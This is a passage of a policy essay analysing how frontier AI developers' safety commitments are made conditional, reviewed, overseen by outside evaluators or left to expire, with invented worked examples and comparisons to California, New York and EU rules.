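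| METR's suggestion, 2023 | Others' scaling poses unacceptable risks, and the developer has tried every other way to prevent them | May keep scaling | Admit that its own scaling is no longer safe, and keep working with governments on limits for everyone |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions | Consult governments and make the case in public as far as possible |
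| Anthropic's policy, 2024 | A rival has passed or will soon pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | May lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A rival has developed or released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own safeguards | Confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
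| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | May decide not to adopt its own | None stated |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0, 2026 | Anthropic clearly leads with a highly capable model, or all rivals with such models have strong safeguards | Must delay until it can show that the risk is contained, or match its rivals | The first duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |

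Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the 2024 exception on the grounds that the company would add little to the risk when a rival was already so careless. OpenAI put the most limits on its exception, and Google DeepMind put the fewest because it presented its measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Each developer would judge for itself whether its condition held.

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reversed the default. Earlier versions required Anthropic to keep its safeguards unless a rival was careless. Version 3.0 requires it to delay only if it has "clear evidence" of its own lead or "strong evidence" that its rivals are careful. The change matters only when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which is most of the time, because the policy no longer constrains it in that case.

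Appendix A also covers the case where a rival has a much better safeguard. If Anthropic could match that safeguard without spending or sacrificing more than the rival did, it promises to make a significant effort to do so, but not necessarily to delay.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 without having used the old exception. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company needed the exception, but decided against it. METR had imagined that a company using the exception would raise a public alarm, but Karnofsky expected that nobody would react and that other developers would learn they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Demanding terms for an exception have little force if the company can avoid them by amending the whole policy.

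### A pledge that binds only if the other side signs

An example with two developers shows the most that a condition about rivals can achieve. Each can pause or race, and each prefers a higher score. The scores are invented.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer pauses | 4 for each | 0 for the developer, 5 for the rival |
| Developer races | 5 for the developer, 0 for the rival | 1 for each |

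Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although they would each get 4 by pausing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies and reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought they might have to pace AI development.

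A developer that promises to pause unconditionally could end up with 0. Suppose instead that each developer can sign a court-enforced pledge to pause, but only if the other signs too. If the rival has signed, the developer gets 4 by signing and 1 by refusing, because refusing releases the rival and both then race. If the rival has not signed, the pledge doesn't bind the developer, so signing makes no difference to what it gets. Signing therefore never leaves it worse off, and if both sign, each gets 3 more than if both race.

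The developers can make this work because anyone can check whether a rival has signed, and a court deals with cheating. The clauses real developers have written depend on how carefully a rival behaves, which is much harder to observe.

### When developers have to watch each other

Suppose no court will enforce the pledges. Each developer promises to pause as long as it believes the other is pausing. A rival gets 4 from an honest pause, 5 if it secretly races and the developer fails to notice, and 1 if the developer notices and races too. If the developer notices 60 percent of the time, cheating is worth 2.6 to the rival on average, less than an honest pause. If the developer notices only 20 percent of the time, cheating is worth 4.2, and the rival will cheat.

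False alarms also undermine the pledges. Suppose the developer wrongly suspects an honest rival 40 percent of the time and races whenever it does. The rival then pauses alone and gets 0, so it averages only 2.4 by staying honest. Cheating averages 2.6, which makes it the better choice even though the developer still catches 60 percent of cheats. With these scores, the rival has a reason to stay honest only if the developer's chance of catching a cheat exceeds its chance of wrongly suspecting an honest rival by more than 25 percentage points.

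A developer can now lose by pledging, because a rival that cheats undetected leaves it with 0 instead of 1. If the developer catches 60 percent of cheats and never raises a false alarm, pledging is still better on average unless the rival is more than 88 percent likely to cheat. But if pausing alone would be a disaster, valued at −10 instead of 0, pledging is better on average only if the chance of cheating is below 41 percent.

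A developer that wrongly concludes its rival has stopped pausing scores 5 instead of 4 for as long as the rival keeps pausing. A developer that judges its rival's conduct for itself therefore has a reason to conclude that the rival has stopped.

Karnofsky doubts that companies can observe each other well enough. Anthropic has trouble finding out what safeguards its rivals use, or even how capable their models are during training or internal use. He fears that a promise to pause whenever Anthropic lacked good evidence about its rivals could commit it to a large sacrifice that nobody thought was a good idea. He regards Appendix A mainly as a statement of intentions that can do little good or harm.

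He also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry, because he thinks some companies near the frontier would welcome a rival's pause. A general pause would keep a second-place company in second place, so its payoff might be 3 when everyone races and only 2 when everyone pauses. That company would never sign, so a conditional pledge would not harm the other developer, but it would not produce a pause.

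If a pledge needed every developer's signature, a single company that refused could keep all the others from being bound. The leading companies could instead pledge among themselves and agree to resume development if an outsider came within, say, six months of them. They would then need a reliable way to measure that gap.

Public positions have shifted since Karnofsky wrote in February 2026. Axios reports that OpenAI researchers signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", and that one signatory, Leo Gao, argued that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. In September Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He warned that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law, for example, generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.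 These statements make it more likely that some leading companies would sign a conditional pledge, but Karnofsky may have had in mind companies that say little in public.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that developers pause in response to a dangerous discovery instead of a rival's carelessness. If one developer's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses some of its work. The others learn of the discovery and pause related work too, and they all resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. In one version, a single auditor tests every participant's models, so the companies do not have to watch each other.

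If one developer's finding of danger required its rivals to stop as well, the developer would lose less by admitting that its model was dangerous. This could relieve some of the pressure that Karnofsky felt at Anthropic to conclude that models were below the thresholds. However, a company that had fallen behind would have a reason to raise a false alarm to stop the leaders, so the auditor would need the power to reject doubtful findings.

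### Whether all developers could weaken together

If safety commitments include exceptions for rivals' conduct, one careless company could lead all the others to drop their safeguards. Suppose one company has created a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and each of four others would add 2 percentage points by dropping a safeguard. Each can truthfully say its contribution is small by comparison, but if all four drop the safeguard, the risk rises to 18 percent. Anthropic's 2024 exception has this weakness because it is based only on the risk that Anthropic would add. A better test would be based on what would happen if every company in the same position used the exception.

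A misreading can start a decline in safeguards even when nobody has been careless. If one developer underestimates a rival's safeguards and cuts its own to match, the rival can then cut its safeguards in response to a real reduction. The decline may be permanent unless the clause requires both developers to restore their safeguards.

Developers can limit the damage from tying commitments to rivals' behavior. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a careless rival helps, but not much if that rival has almost no safeguards. A minimum that applies whatever rivals do is better. Anthropic has kept its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse as such a minimum. Its new 14-day wait before using a leading model to improve later ones doesn't seem to depend on rivals either. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that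 the wait may become longer. A company can usually make a precaution unconditional if it causes only a two-week delay.

Whether a condition weakens safety also depends on what the developer would have promised without it. If a company would never agree to pause alone, a promise to pause when others do can only add to its commitments. In the two-developer example, neither side would sign without the condition. The objection is much stronger when a company adds an exception to an unconditional promise that it would otherwise have kept. So people who thought Anthropic would have kept its pause commitment have reason to see Appendix A as a loss, while those who never expected it to pause can see it as a small gain.

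### Conditions about evidence

If a commitment depends on evidence about the developer's own models, the developer doesn't have to learn its rivals' secrets, but the wording matters a great deal. Suppose a developer promises to filter biology questions until a trial finds that its models give novices no significant help in the laboratory. The 2026 trial with 153 novices would have released it. If the developer had instead promised to keep the filter until a trial ruled out a doubling of novices' success rate, it would still have had to keep the filter after the same trial, because the results were compatible with a larger increase.

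The looser version also gives the company a reason to run a small trial that is unlikely to detect anything, since that would be enough to escape the commitment. It would need a large trial to escape under the stricter version.

Even a numerical condition leaves room for disagreement. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is an acceleration by a factor of 2. The company's public report in August 2026 put the acceleration below that threshold, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic wrote in it that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

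In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That week Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the threshold's definition with METR's public findings and concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation, and this conclusion was firmer than METR's own.

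These readings could have had very different consequences if the threshold had still triggered a pause. A commitment that depends on evidence therefore needs a named person or body to interpret the evidence, and a default for when the answer is unclear. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had both. The company had to treat a model as dangerous if it could not show otherwise. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision, so the people interpreting the evidence worked for the company that would have to stop. They could also approve a quicker or simpler substitute for a required safeguard if it gave the same level of assurance.

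### Making exceptions costly

A developer could be free to make an exception whenever it likes, but face a penalty for doing so. Susanne Lohmann studied this arrangement in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). A government tempted to create surprise inflation can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This banker resists the temptation but also does too little about unemployment in a severe crisis. Lohmann therefore let the government overrule the banker if it accepts a fixed penalty.

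In ordinary times, the penalty for overruling the banker outweighs what the government would gain, so the banker acts freely. In a severe crisis, the banker knows the government would be willing to accept the penalty, and gives way just enough that overruling isn't worthwhile. The government never overrules the banker, but policy still becomes more flexible in emergencies. Lohmann proved that the best penalty is above zero but not so high that the government could never accept it.

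A fee for setting aside an AI safeguard would work less well, because it stops exceptions that are worth little to the company, which are not necessarily the ones that harm the public. If the fee were $50 million, a company would pay it to drop a useless filter that costs $200 million in sales, but not one that costs $20 million. It would also pay to drop a sound safeguard that was delaying a $2 billion launch. In Lohmann's model, the government most wants to overrule the central banker when flexibility is also most useful to society, but a launch that is valuable to a company need not be such a time.

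Changing a commitment can also take effort or damage a company's reputation. Karnofsky spent a year working on the new policy, and he says he wants changing the policy to involve some friction, though less than he met. Requiring a company to justify each exception with evidence that outsiders can check may distinguish good exceptions from bad ones better than charging money does, because the company can easily provide that evidence when a safeguard is useless but will find it hard when the safeguard works.

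### Checking the facts before granting an exception

Halac and Yared's 2020 paper on costly verification deals with a decision-maker who knows more than the person setting the rule and is biased towards going too far. The rule-setter can pay for an audit that reveals what the decision-maker knows.

When audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets the decision-maker do anything up to a threshold without asking. Beyond the threshold, the decision-maker can request an audit and then do whatever the facts justify. One who wants to go only slightly over has to stay at the threshold, because the gain would not be worth the cost of an audit. If audits are more expensive, it can be better to audit only requests in the middle of the range.

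Halac and Yared also considered a rule-setter who cannot commit to imposing a decision that the audit has shown to be wrong. Many regulators would be in this position, since they would struggle to defend a safeguard that their own investigation had found useless. For such a rule-setter, a threshold with an escape clause is always best.

The threshold could be a set of minimum safeguards that an AI developer could not remove without an audit. The main difficulty in applying the model this way is that audits in the model always reveal the truth, whereas even METR's long investigation of Anthropic left room for doubt. Real reviewers will sometimes approve bad changes and block good ones.

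### How good a reviewer has to be

The earlier worked example can show how many mistakes a reviewer can make and still be useful. When the rule had a 70 percent chance of being sound, the expected loss was 2.8 for a free developer and 1.8 for a bound one.

Now suppose the developer needs a reviewer's approval to drop the rule. A bad change drops a sound rule, and a good change drops a bad one. The expected loss is then

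2.8 × (share of bad changes approved) + 1.8 × (share of good changes blocked).

A reviewer who stops 75 percent of bad changes and allows 80 percent of good ones reduces the loss to 0.70 + 0.36 = 1.06.

| Arrangement | Bad changes stopped | Good changes allowed | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer is free | 0 percent | 100 percent | 2.80 |
| Developer is bound | 100 percent | 0 percent | 1.80 |
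| Reviewer tosses a coin | 50 percent | 50 percent | 2.30 |
| Lenient reviewer | 30 percent | 95 percent | 2.05 |
| Strict reviewer | 95 percent | 40 percent | 1.22 |
| Reviewer in the example | 75 percent | 80 percent | 1.06 |

A reviewer does better than binding only if it approves good changes more than about 1.56 times (2.8/1.8) as often as bad ones. The reviewer in the example approves good changes 3.2 times as often. A reviewer that approved 80 percent of good changes would need to block only about 49 percent of bad ones. The lenient reviewer approves nearly all good changes but does worse than binding because its ratio is too low.

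The standard rises steeply as dropping a sound rule becomes more harmful. If dropping one did 100 units of harm instead of 10, and keeping a bad rule still did 6, a reviewer who allowed 80 percent of good changes would have to stop about 95 percent of bad ones. A good reviewer who stopped fewer would be worse than a rule with no exceptions. If keeping a bad rule also did ten times as much harm, for example because a reckless rival took the lead as a result, the standard would return to 49 percent.

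The calculation leaves out losses caused by the review, including those from delay. If these averaged more than 0.74 units, they would cancel the whole advantage over binding. The calculation also assumes that the company would ask for bad changes just as often without a reviewer, but a company might ask more often if it could leave the responsibility to someone else. If it tried to drop sound rules 80 percent of the time instead of 40, the expected loss with the reviewer in the example would rise to 1.76, barely better than binding.

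### Anthropic's board and trust

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve Risk Reports, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve them when an argument about the risks from rivals plays a major role. The trust therefore has a veto over something much like the old exception for rivals' conduct. But Anthropic does not specify who decides whether such an argument played a major role.

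The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, the board approves them, and the trust has no veto. If the trust refused to approve a Risk Report, the board could remove the requirement for the trust's approval. The trust's power to appoint directors makes this less likely, though the directors it appoints can still disagree with it.

The board is well informed and can act quickly, so it is unlikely to block many good amendments. It is harder to trust the board to stop bad ones, because Amodei both sits on it and proposes the amendments, and the directors are responsible for a company that loses revenue when it holds back a model. The board approved every published revision, including the removal of the pause commitment. It may have rejected other proposals, or management may have decided not to make them because it expected a refusal. But nothing public shows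 that the board can distinguish good changes from bad ones as well as the reviewer in the example.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the METR team had six evaluators and that Anthropic could not veto what they published.

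This was a real change from the older terms, which still applied to another review that METR published in the same month. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it. The company redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But readers of a review done on those terms can't rule out that the company suppressed a harsher one.

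Anthropic can still redact confidential information, as it did extensively in METR's November assessment. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew how much was withheld, but they still had to take METR's judgement partly on trust.

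Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too little independence, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's own rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports exclude people with financial interests in the company or with family, romantic or household ties to its staff, but not friends of its staff.

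Gyges wrote this criticism a month before Anthropic announced the terms. The right to publish addresses part of it, because a company that ended METR's access after an unwelcome report would attract attention. But the evaluators' authority still depends on Anthropic's consent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks. A bank can't send its supervisor away and may have to change its conduct if the supervisor orders it to.

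An evaluator who can only report may still do a lot of good. In the worked example, suppose the prospect of a critical report made the developer drop sound rules 20 percent of the time instead of 40. The expected loss from leaving the developer free would fall from 2.8 to 1.4, which is better than the 1.8 from binding. Reporting would beat binding if it brought that rate below about 26 percent, and it would not block any good amendments.

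There is little evidence of how much difference such reports make. Five days after METR's findings, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold. The findings may have influenced that announcement, but the company also had a legal reason to be candid with investors.

Evaluators could also help with conditions about rivals. An organisation working inside several companies could tell each of them whether the others were keeping a pledge, without passing on their technical secrets. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. In the two-developer example, they would be useful if they made cheating easier to catch without adding many false alarms. Every company whose conduct mattered would have to let them in. Amodei now proposes making embedded evaluators part of federal legislation.

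Anthropic has the parts of an independent approval process but has not combined them. METR has access to the evidence but cannot refuse a change, while the trust can refuse some decisions but probably knows much less about the models. Anthropic could require the trust's consent to any amendment that weakens a safeguard, and have METR advise the trust first. It would also have to stop the board from repealing this requirement on its own, or the board could remove it as it removed the pause commitment.

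## Commitments that expire or must be reviewed

An expiry date takes effect without anyone having to judge whether a condition holds, as someone must when a commitment depends on rivals, evidence or independent approval. A developer could bind itself for two years and then be free to reconsider, whatever anyone thinks of the evidence. But the commitment would end on schedule even if it were still sound.

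### What happens if nobody acts

A sunset clause ends a promise, or only the penalties for breaking it, on a set date unless someone renews it. A compulsory review makes the developer reconsider the promise on a schedule but doesn't require any change. A notice period makes the developer announce a change to the promise some months before it takes effect. A one-way rule lets the developer tighten the promise freely but makes loosening it difficult, for example by requiring a regulator's consent.

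| Design | What happens if nobody acts | Who has to win others over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunset clause | The promise ends | Those who want to keep it |
| Compulsory review | The promise continues unchanged | Those who want to change it |
| Notice period, before notice | The promise continues | No one, since the developer can give notice alone |
| Notice period, after notice | The change takes effect on the announced date | Those who oppose the change |
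| One-way rule | The promise continues | Those who want to loosen it |

Whether a commitment lapses or continues by default matters because agreement is hard to reach. Suppose seven parties must all approve each renewal of a sound commitment, and each is independently 90 percent likely to agree. The commitment would have a 48 percent chance of surviving one renewal and an 11 percent chance of surviving three. If it continued by default, the same disagreement would leave it in place, along with any mistakes in it.

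### How long a promise should bind

The earlier worked example covered a single occasion. In it, a developer free to drop a sound rule had a 40 percent chance of doing so (t), dropping it caused 10 units of harm (H), and keeping a bad rule caused 6 (M). Binding was better if the chance that the rule was sound (s) was above 0.6.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rule now applies for three years and s falls from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.5 as models change.

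| Year | Chance that the rule is sound (s) | Expected loss if free | Expected loss if bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | | 8.4 | 5.4 |

The best choice is to bind the developer for two years and then release it, for a total loss of 0.6 + 1.8 + 2.0 = 4.4. After release, the developer may drop the rule, but if the rule is still sound in the third year, the developer has a 60 percent chance of keeping it.

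The best term is shorter if the rule goes out of date faster. In the next table, s always starts at 0.9.

| Yearly fall in s | Never bind | Bind for one year | Bind for two years | Bind for three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 6.6 | 4.6 | **3.6** |
| 0.2 | 8.4 | 5.4 | **4.4** | 5.4 |
| 0.4 | 6.0 | **3.0** | 4.0 | 9.0 |

When s falls by 0.4 a year, binding for all three years is worse than never binding, but binding for only one year is still clearly better than never binding. Rapid change is therefore a better reason to shorten commitments than to avoid them.

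Nobody has measured how quickly AI safety commitments go out of date. Anthropic defined its threshold for automated AI research in three quite different ways between May 2025 and July 2026, which suggests that a promise tied to a detailed threshold should bind for about a year. A promise to protect model weights from theft will probably stay sound for longer, so a developer could give the two promises different expiry dates instead of setting one for its whole framework.

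An expiry date can also be combined with a reviewer. The reviewer in the earlier example, who stopped 75 percent of bad changes and allowed 80 percent of good ones, would alone reduce the three-year loss to 3.18. Binding the developer outright for the first year, when the rule is most likely to be sound, and using the reviewer after that would reduce it to 2.76. If no good reviewer is available, a sunset clause is a crude substitute.

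### If the danger peaks after the promise ends

The two-year term was best partly because the harm from dropping a sound rule, H, stayed the same over time. AI developers expect their models to become more dangerous, so a promise could expire when it matters most. For example, H could be 10 in the first two years and 40 in the third.

| Term | Total loss with H at 40 in year 3 | Total loss if M also quadruples in year 3 |
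| --- | --- | --- |
| Never bind | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Bind for two years | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Bind for three years | 5.4 | 14.4 |

With only H higher, releasing the developer after two years nearly doubles the loss, even though the rule is as likely to be wrong as right by then. A smaller increase in H would also change the answer, because binding is better in the third year whenever H is above 15. Binding would also be better if H stayed at 10 but a stronger temptation raised the developer's chance of dropping a sound rule above 60 percent.

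If a bad rule also does four times as much harm, for example because it would let a reckless rival take the lead at the worst moment, the two-year term is best again. People who disagree about whether a promise should still hold after very capable AI arrives may therefore disagree mainly about the danger from rivals.

One solution is to end the promise at a milestone instead of on a date. InfoQ's Chinese report *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (roughly, "I really hope Google crushes them", 2026) says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that the leading developers agree not to pass a set level of capability until their monitoring and safeguards reached specified milestones. Such a limit stays in place if nobody acts, so it cannot run out during a dangerous period, but it could last indefinitely if the developers chose a milestone that nobody can reach.

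Forecasts could help developers choose when a commitment expires. The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers to estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached. A developer could make its commitment last until well after that date. But the developer makes the estimate itself, and forecasting an earlier date would shorten the commitment.

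### What happened to temporary laws

Legislatures have used expiry dates for centuries. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the American legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that they are especially useful for newly recognised risks. Lawmakers can act before they know much, see what happens, and decide again with better information. An expiry date can also make a law easier to pass, because its opponents are conceding less. But its supporters later have to assemble a majority again just to keep it.

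Gersen also argued that expiry dates can help a legislature get information from a better-informed executive agency. The agency wants its powers renewed, so it has a reason to explain how it has used them. This works less well for a promise that restricts an AI developer. The developer has the information but may be happy to see the promise lapse, and would then gain nothing by helping anyone argue for renewal. To get the same benefit, a legislature would have to put the expiry date on something the developer wants, such as permission to operate.

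American rules on security at chemical plants show how a law can lapse without anyone deciding that it was wrong. In 2006 Congress authorised the Department of Homeland Security to make plants protect dangerous chemicals from terrorists, but only for three years. Congress repeatedly extended the programme, and in July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it again. The Senate could meet the deadline only if no senator objected, and Rand Paul did. The department lost its power to inspect more than 3,000 high-risk plants, and two years later Congress still had not restored it.

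A temporary commitment can also be renewed long past its original end date. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what nuclear companies have to pay after an accident. Congress gave it a ten-year term, expecting that private insurers would by then know enough to cover the risk themselves. The insurers did not take it over, and Congress kept renewing the law. In 2024 it extended the law by about 40 years, to the end of 2065.

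These are only two cases, but neither expiry date worked as the three-year example assumes. The chemical rules ended because of a procedural obstacle, not because they were outdated. The nuclear law has lasted nearly seven decades, although the expectation behind its original term proved wrong. A sunset clause guarantees a chance to reconsider a rule, but the decision to keep it or let it lapse may have little to do with whether it is still sound.

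### How current laws treat changes to a framework

The two most prominent state laws on frontier AI rely on review and disclosure, and neither puts an expiry date on a developer's framework. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

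SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after changing its framework to publish its reasons. A developer could loosen its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new terms on 2 March, and publish its reasons on 31 March. A careful reader might notice the change sooner, because SB 53 requires a report at the time of release that summarises the risk assessments and other steps the developer took under its framework. But nobody outside the company gets a chance to object before the change is made. If California required publication 30 days before a change, it would create a notice period without giving the state any new power to block changes.

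New York's RAISE Act uses the same yearly review and 30-day period. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also contains something closer to a sunset clause. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years.

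Here the permission expires instead of the restriction, so the developer has to act. The developer has to disclose little in the statement, mainly who owns the company and whom to contact, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A legislature that wanted regular safety reviews could use the same design but require more in the statement and set a larger penalty. For example, a developer might have to show every two years that its framework still covered its newest models.

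The European code of practice goes further. A developer that signs it must assess its framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. The possible reasons Samwald and colleagues list include serious incidents, near misses and safeguards that have become less effective. In the assessment, the developer must consider how it expects to build and use its models over the next 12 months and record any failures to follow the framework.

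With each update, the developer must include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. The code also requires the framework to be "at least state-of-the-art", so an unchanged framework can become inadequate when the best available methods improve. But the standard depends on what the industry does, so it offers less protection if all the leading developers weaken their practices together.

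| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular review of the framework | At least yearly | At least yearly | Every 12 months, or sooner with cause |
| Disclosure of a change | Published with reasons within 30 days | Published with reasons within 30 days | Sent to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog |
| Who can change the law's compute threshold | The legislature | The legislature | The European Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects |

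The rules for updating the laws themselves differ more. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model, including the compute threshold. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would cover it, and whether outsiders could verify this. It cannot change the definition itself. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will recommend updates from 2028. It can add reporting requirements on its own, but the law gives it no express power to change the threshold.

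SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have given a new state division more control by letting it update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Under the European AI Act, the Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold to keep up with technology. An amendment takes effect if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, which they can extend to six. The Commission's power to make these amendments lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

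If nobody acts, all three thresholds stay where they are. Leaving them to legislatures guards against an agency that is too friendly to developers, but a technical correction then has to compete with everything else on the legislature's agenda. New legislation may also use an outdated figure. According to InfoQ, David Sacks complained that a sample bill Anthropic circulated in Congress set its threshold at 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what today's frontier models take. Sacks argued that the bill would burden small companies that adapt existing models.

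### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new leading model for research meant to make later models more capable. Constantin reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment. According to InfoQ, the wait doesn't apply to security or alignment work, which a model can start as soon as Anthropic has found it safe, and Anthropic will publish any changes to the waiting period.

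The wait is meant to keep a new model from immediately working on its successor, and to give researchers time to study the new model first. Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait. His proposal, quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would start at 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency "increase it substantially". The agency would have no discretion to shorten it. Anthropic recommended 60 to 90 days but adopted 14, a gap The Straits Times attributed to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors.

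Researchers have estimated how much such waits would slow AI development. Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, models the path from today's AI to much more capable systems. The estimates below are medians with wide ranges.

| Wait | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
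| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which is generous to the proposal. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These results are similar to Lifland's, but they are not independent confirmation because they come from the same organisation's model.

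The wait applies to each new model, so the total delay is longer than a single wait. Gould and Bostock explain that it is not much longer, because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. They contrast this delay with the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing could provide. Still, even a wait that adds little delay could improve safety a good deal if the company used the time to find a serious fault in the model.

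The same fact means that an unnecessary wait does little harm. In the worked example, if the harm from keeping a bad rule were 0.6 instead of 6, with the other numbers unchanged, binding would be worthwhile whenever the rule had more than a 13 percent chance of being sound. A short wait is therefore a better candidate for a binding rule than an open-ended pause. At present the wait is only a company policy, and Anthropic could shorten or abandon it.

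A fixed wait also has a weak default, because the company may use the model after 14 days even if nobody has tested it properly. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum period reserved for testing. The developer would give an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact version of a model, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to appear.

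The proposal also puts a time limit on exceptions. In an emergency, such as an attack by a harmful model that a newly trained model could stop, the auditor could release one named version early for that purpose alone. The legislature or a standards body would then have to confirm or revoke the exception by a deadline. This would let a developer get a quick answer without making the exception permanent.

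### Waiting out the clock

If a promise will soon expire, a developer may wait it out instead of meeting its conditions. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model until it builds a safeguard, which would take ten months. If the promise has two years left, building the safeguard is the quickest way to release the model. If it has six months left, waiting is quicker and costs less. During the last ten months, the promise still delays the release but no longer gives the developer a reason to build the safeguard.

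Lengthening the term only moves those ten months to a later date. It would be better to decide on renewal at least ten months before the promise expires, so that the company knows whether waiting will work. The promise could also continue to cover any model the company trained during the term. The company might then delay training, but it couldn't finish a dangerous model and hold it until the promise expired. Anthropic's 14-day wait mostly avoids the problem because it starts again with each model.

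A commitment can have a notice period instead of a fixed end date. If the developer must give a year's notice before ending it, the commitment always has at least a year left until the developer gives notice. Many treaties work this way. The United States announced in December 2001 that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which required six months' notice, and left in June 2002. The government did not change its mind during those months, but Russia and others had time to prepare.

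In AI, six months could cover a crucial period. If Anthropic had needed to give six months' notice when it removed its pause commitment in February 2026, the commitment would have lasted until late August. It would still have applied to the mid-July models that METR thought had plausibly crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic might therefore have had to decide whether to pause while its critics, staff and regulators were still debating the change. It might also have felt more of the pressure on its judgment that Karnofsky described.

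A notice period also delays corrections. If Anthropic had been required to give six months' notice, its counterproductive testing schedule would have lasted that much longer. Developers could set a short period for technical corrections and a long one for changes that weaken safeguards, but they would need someone else to decide which changes counted as technical.

### Whether renewal reopens every fight

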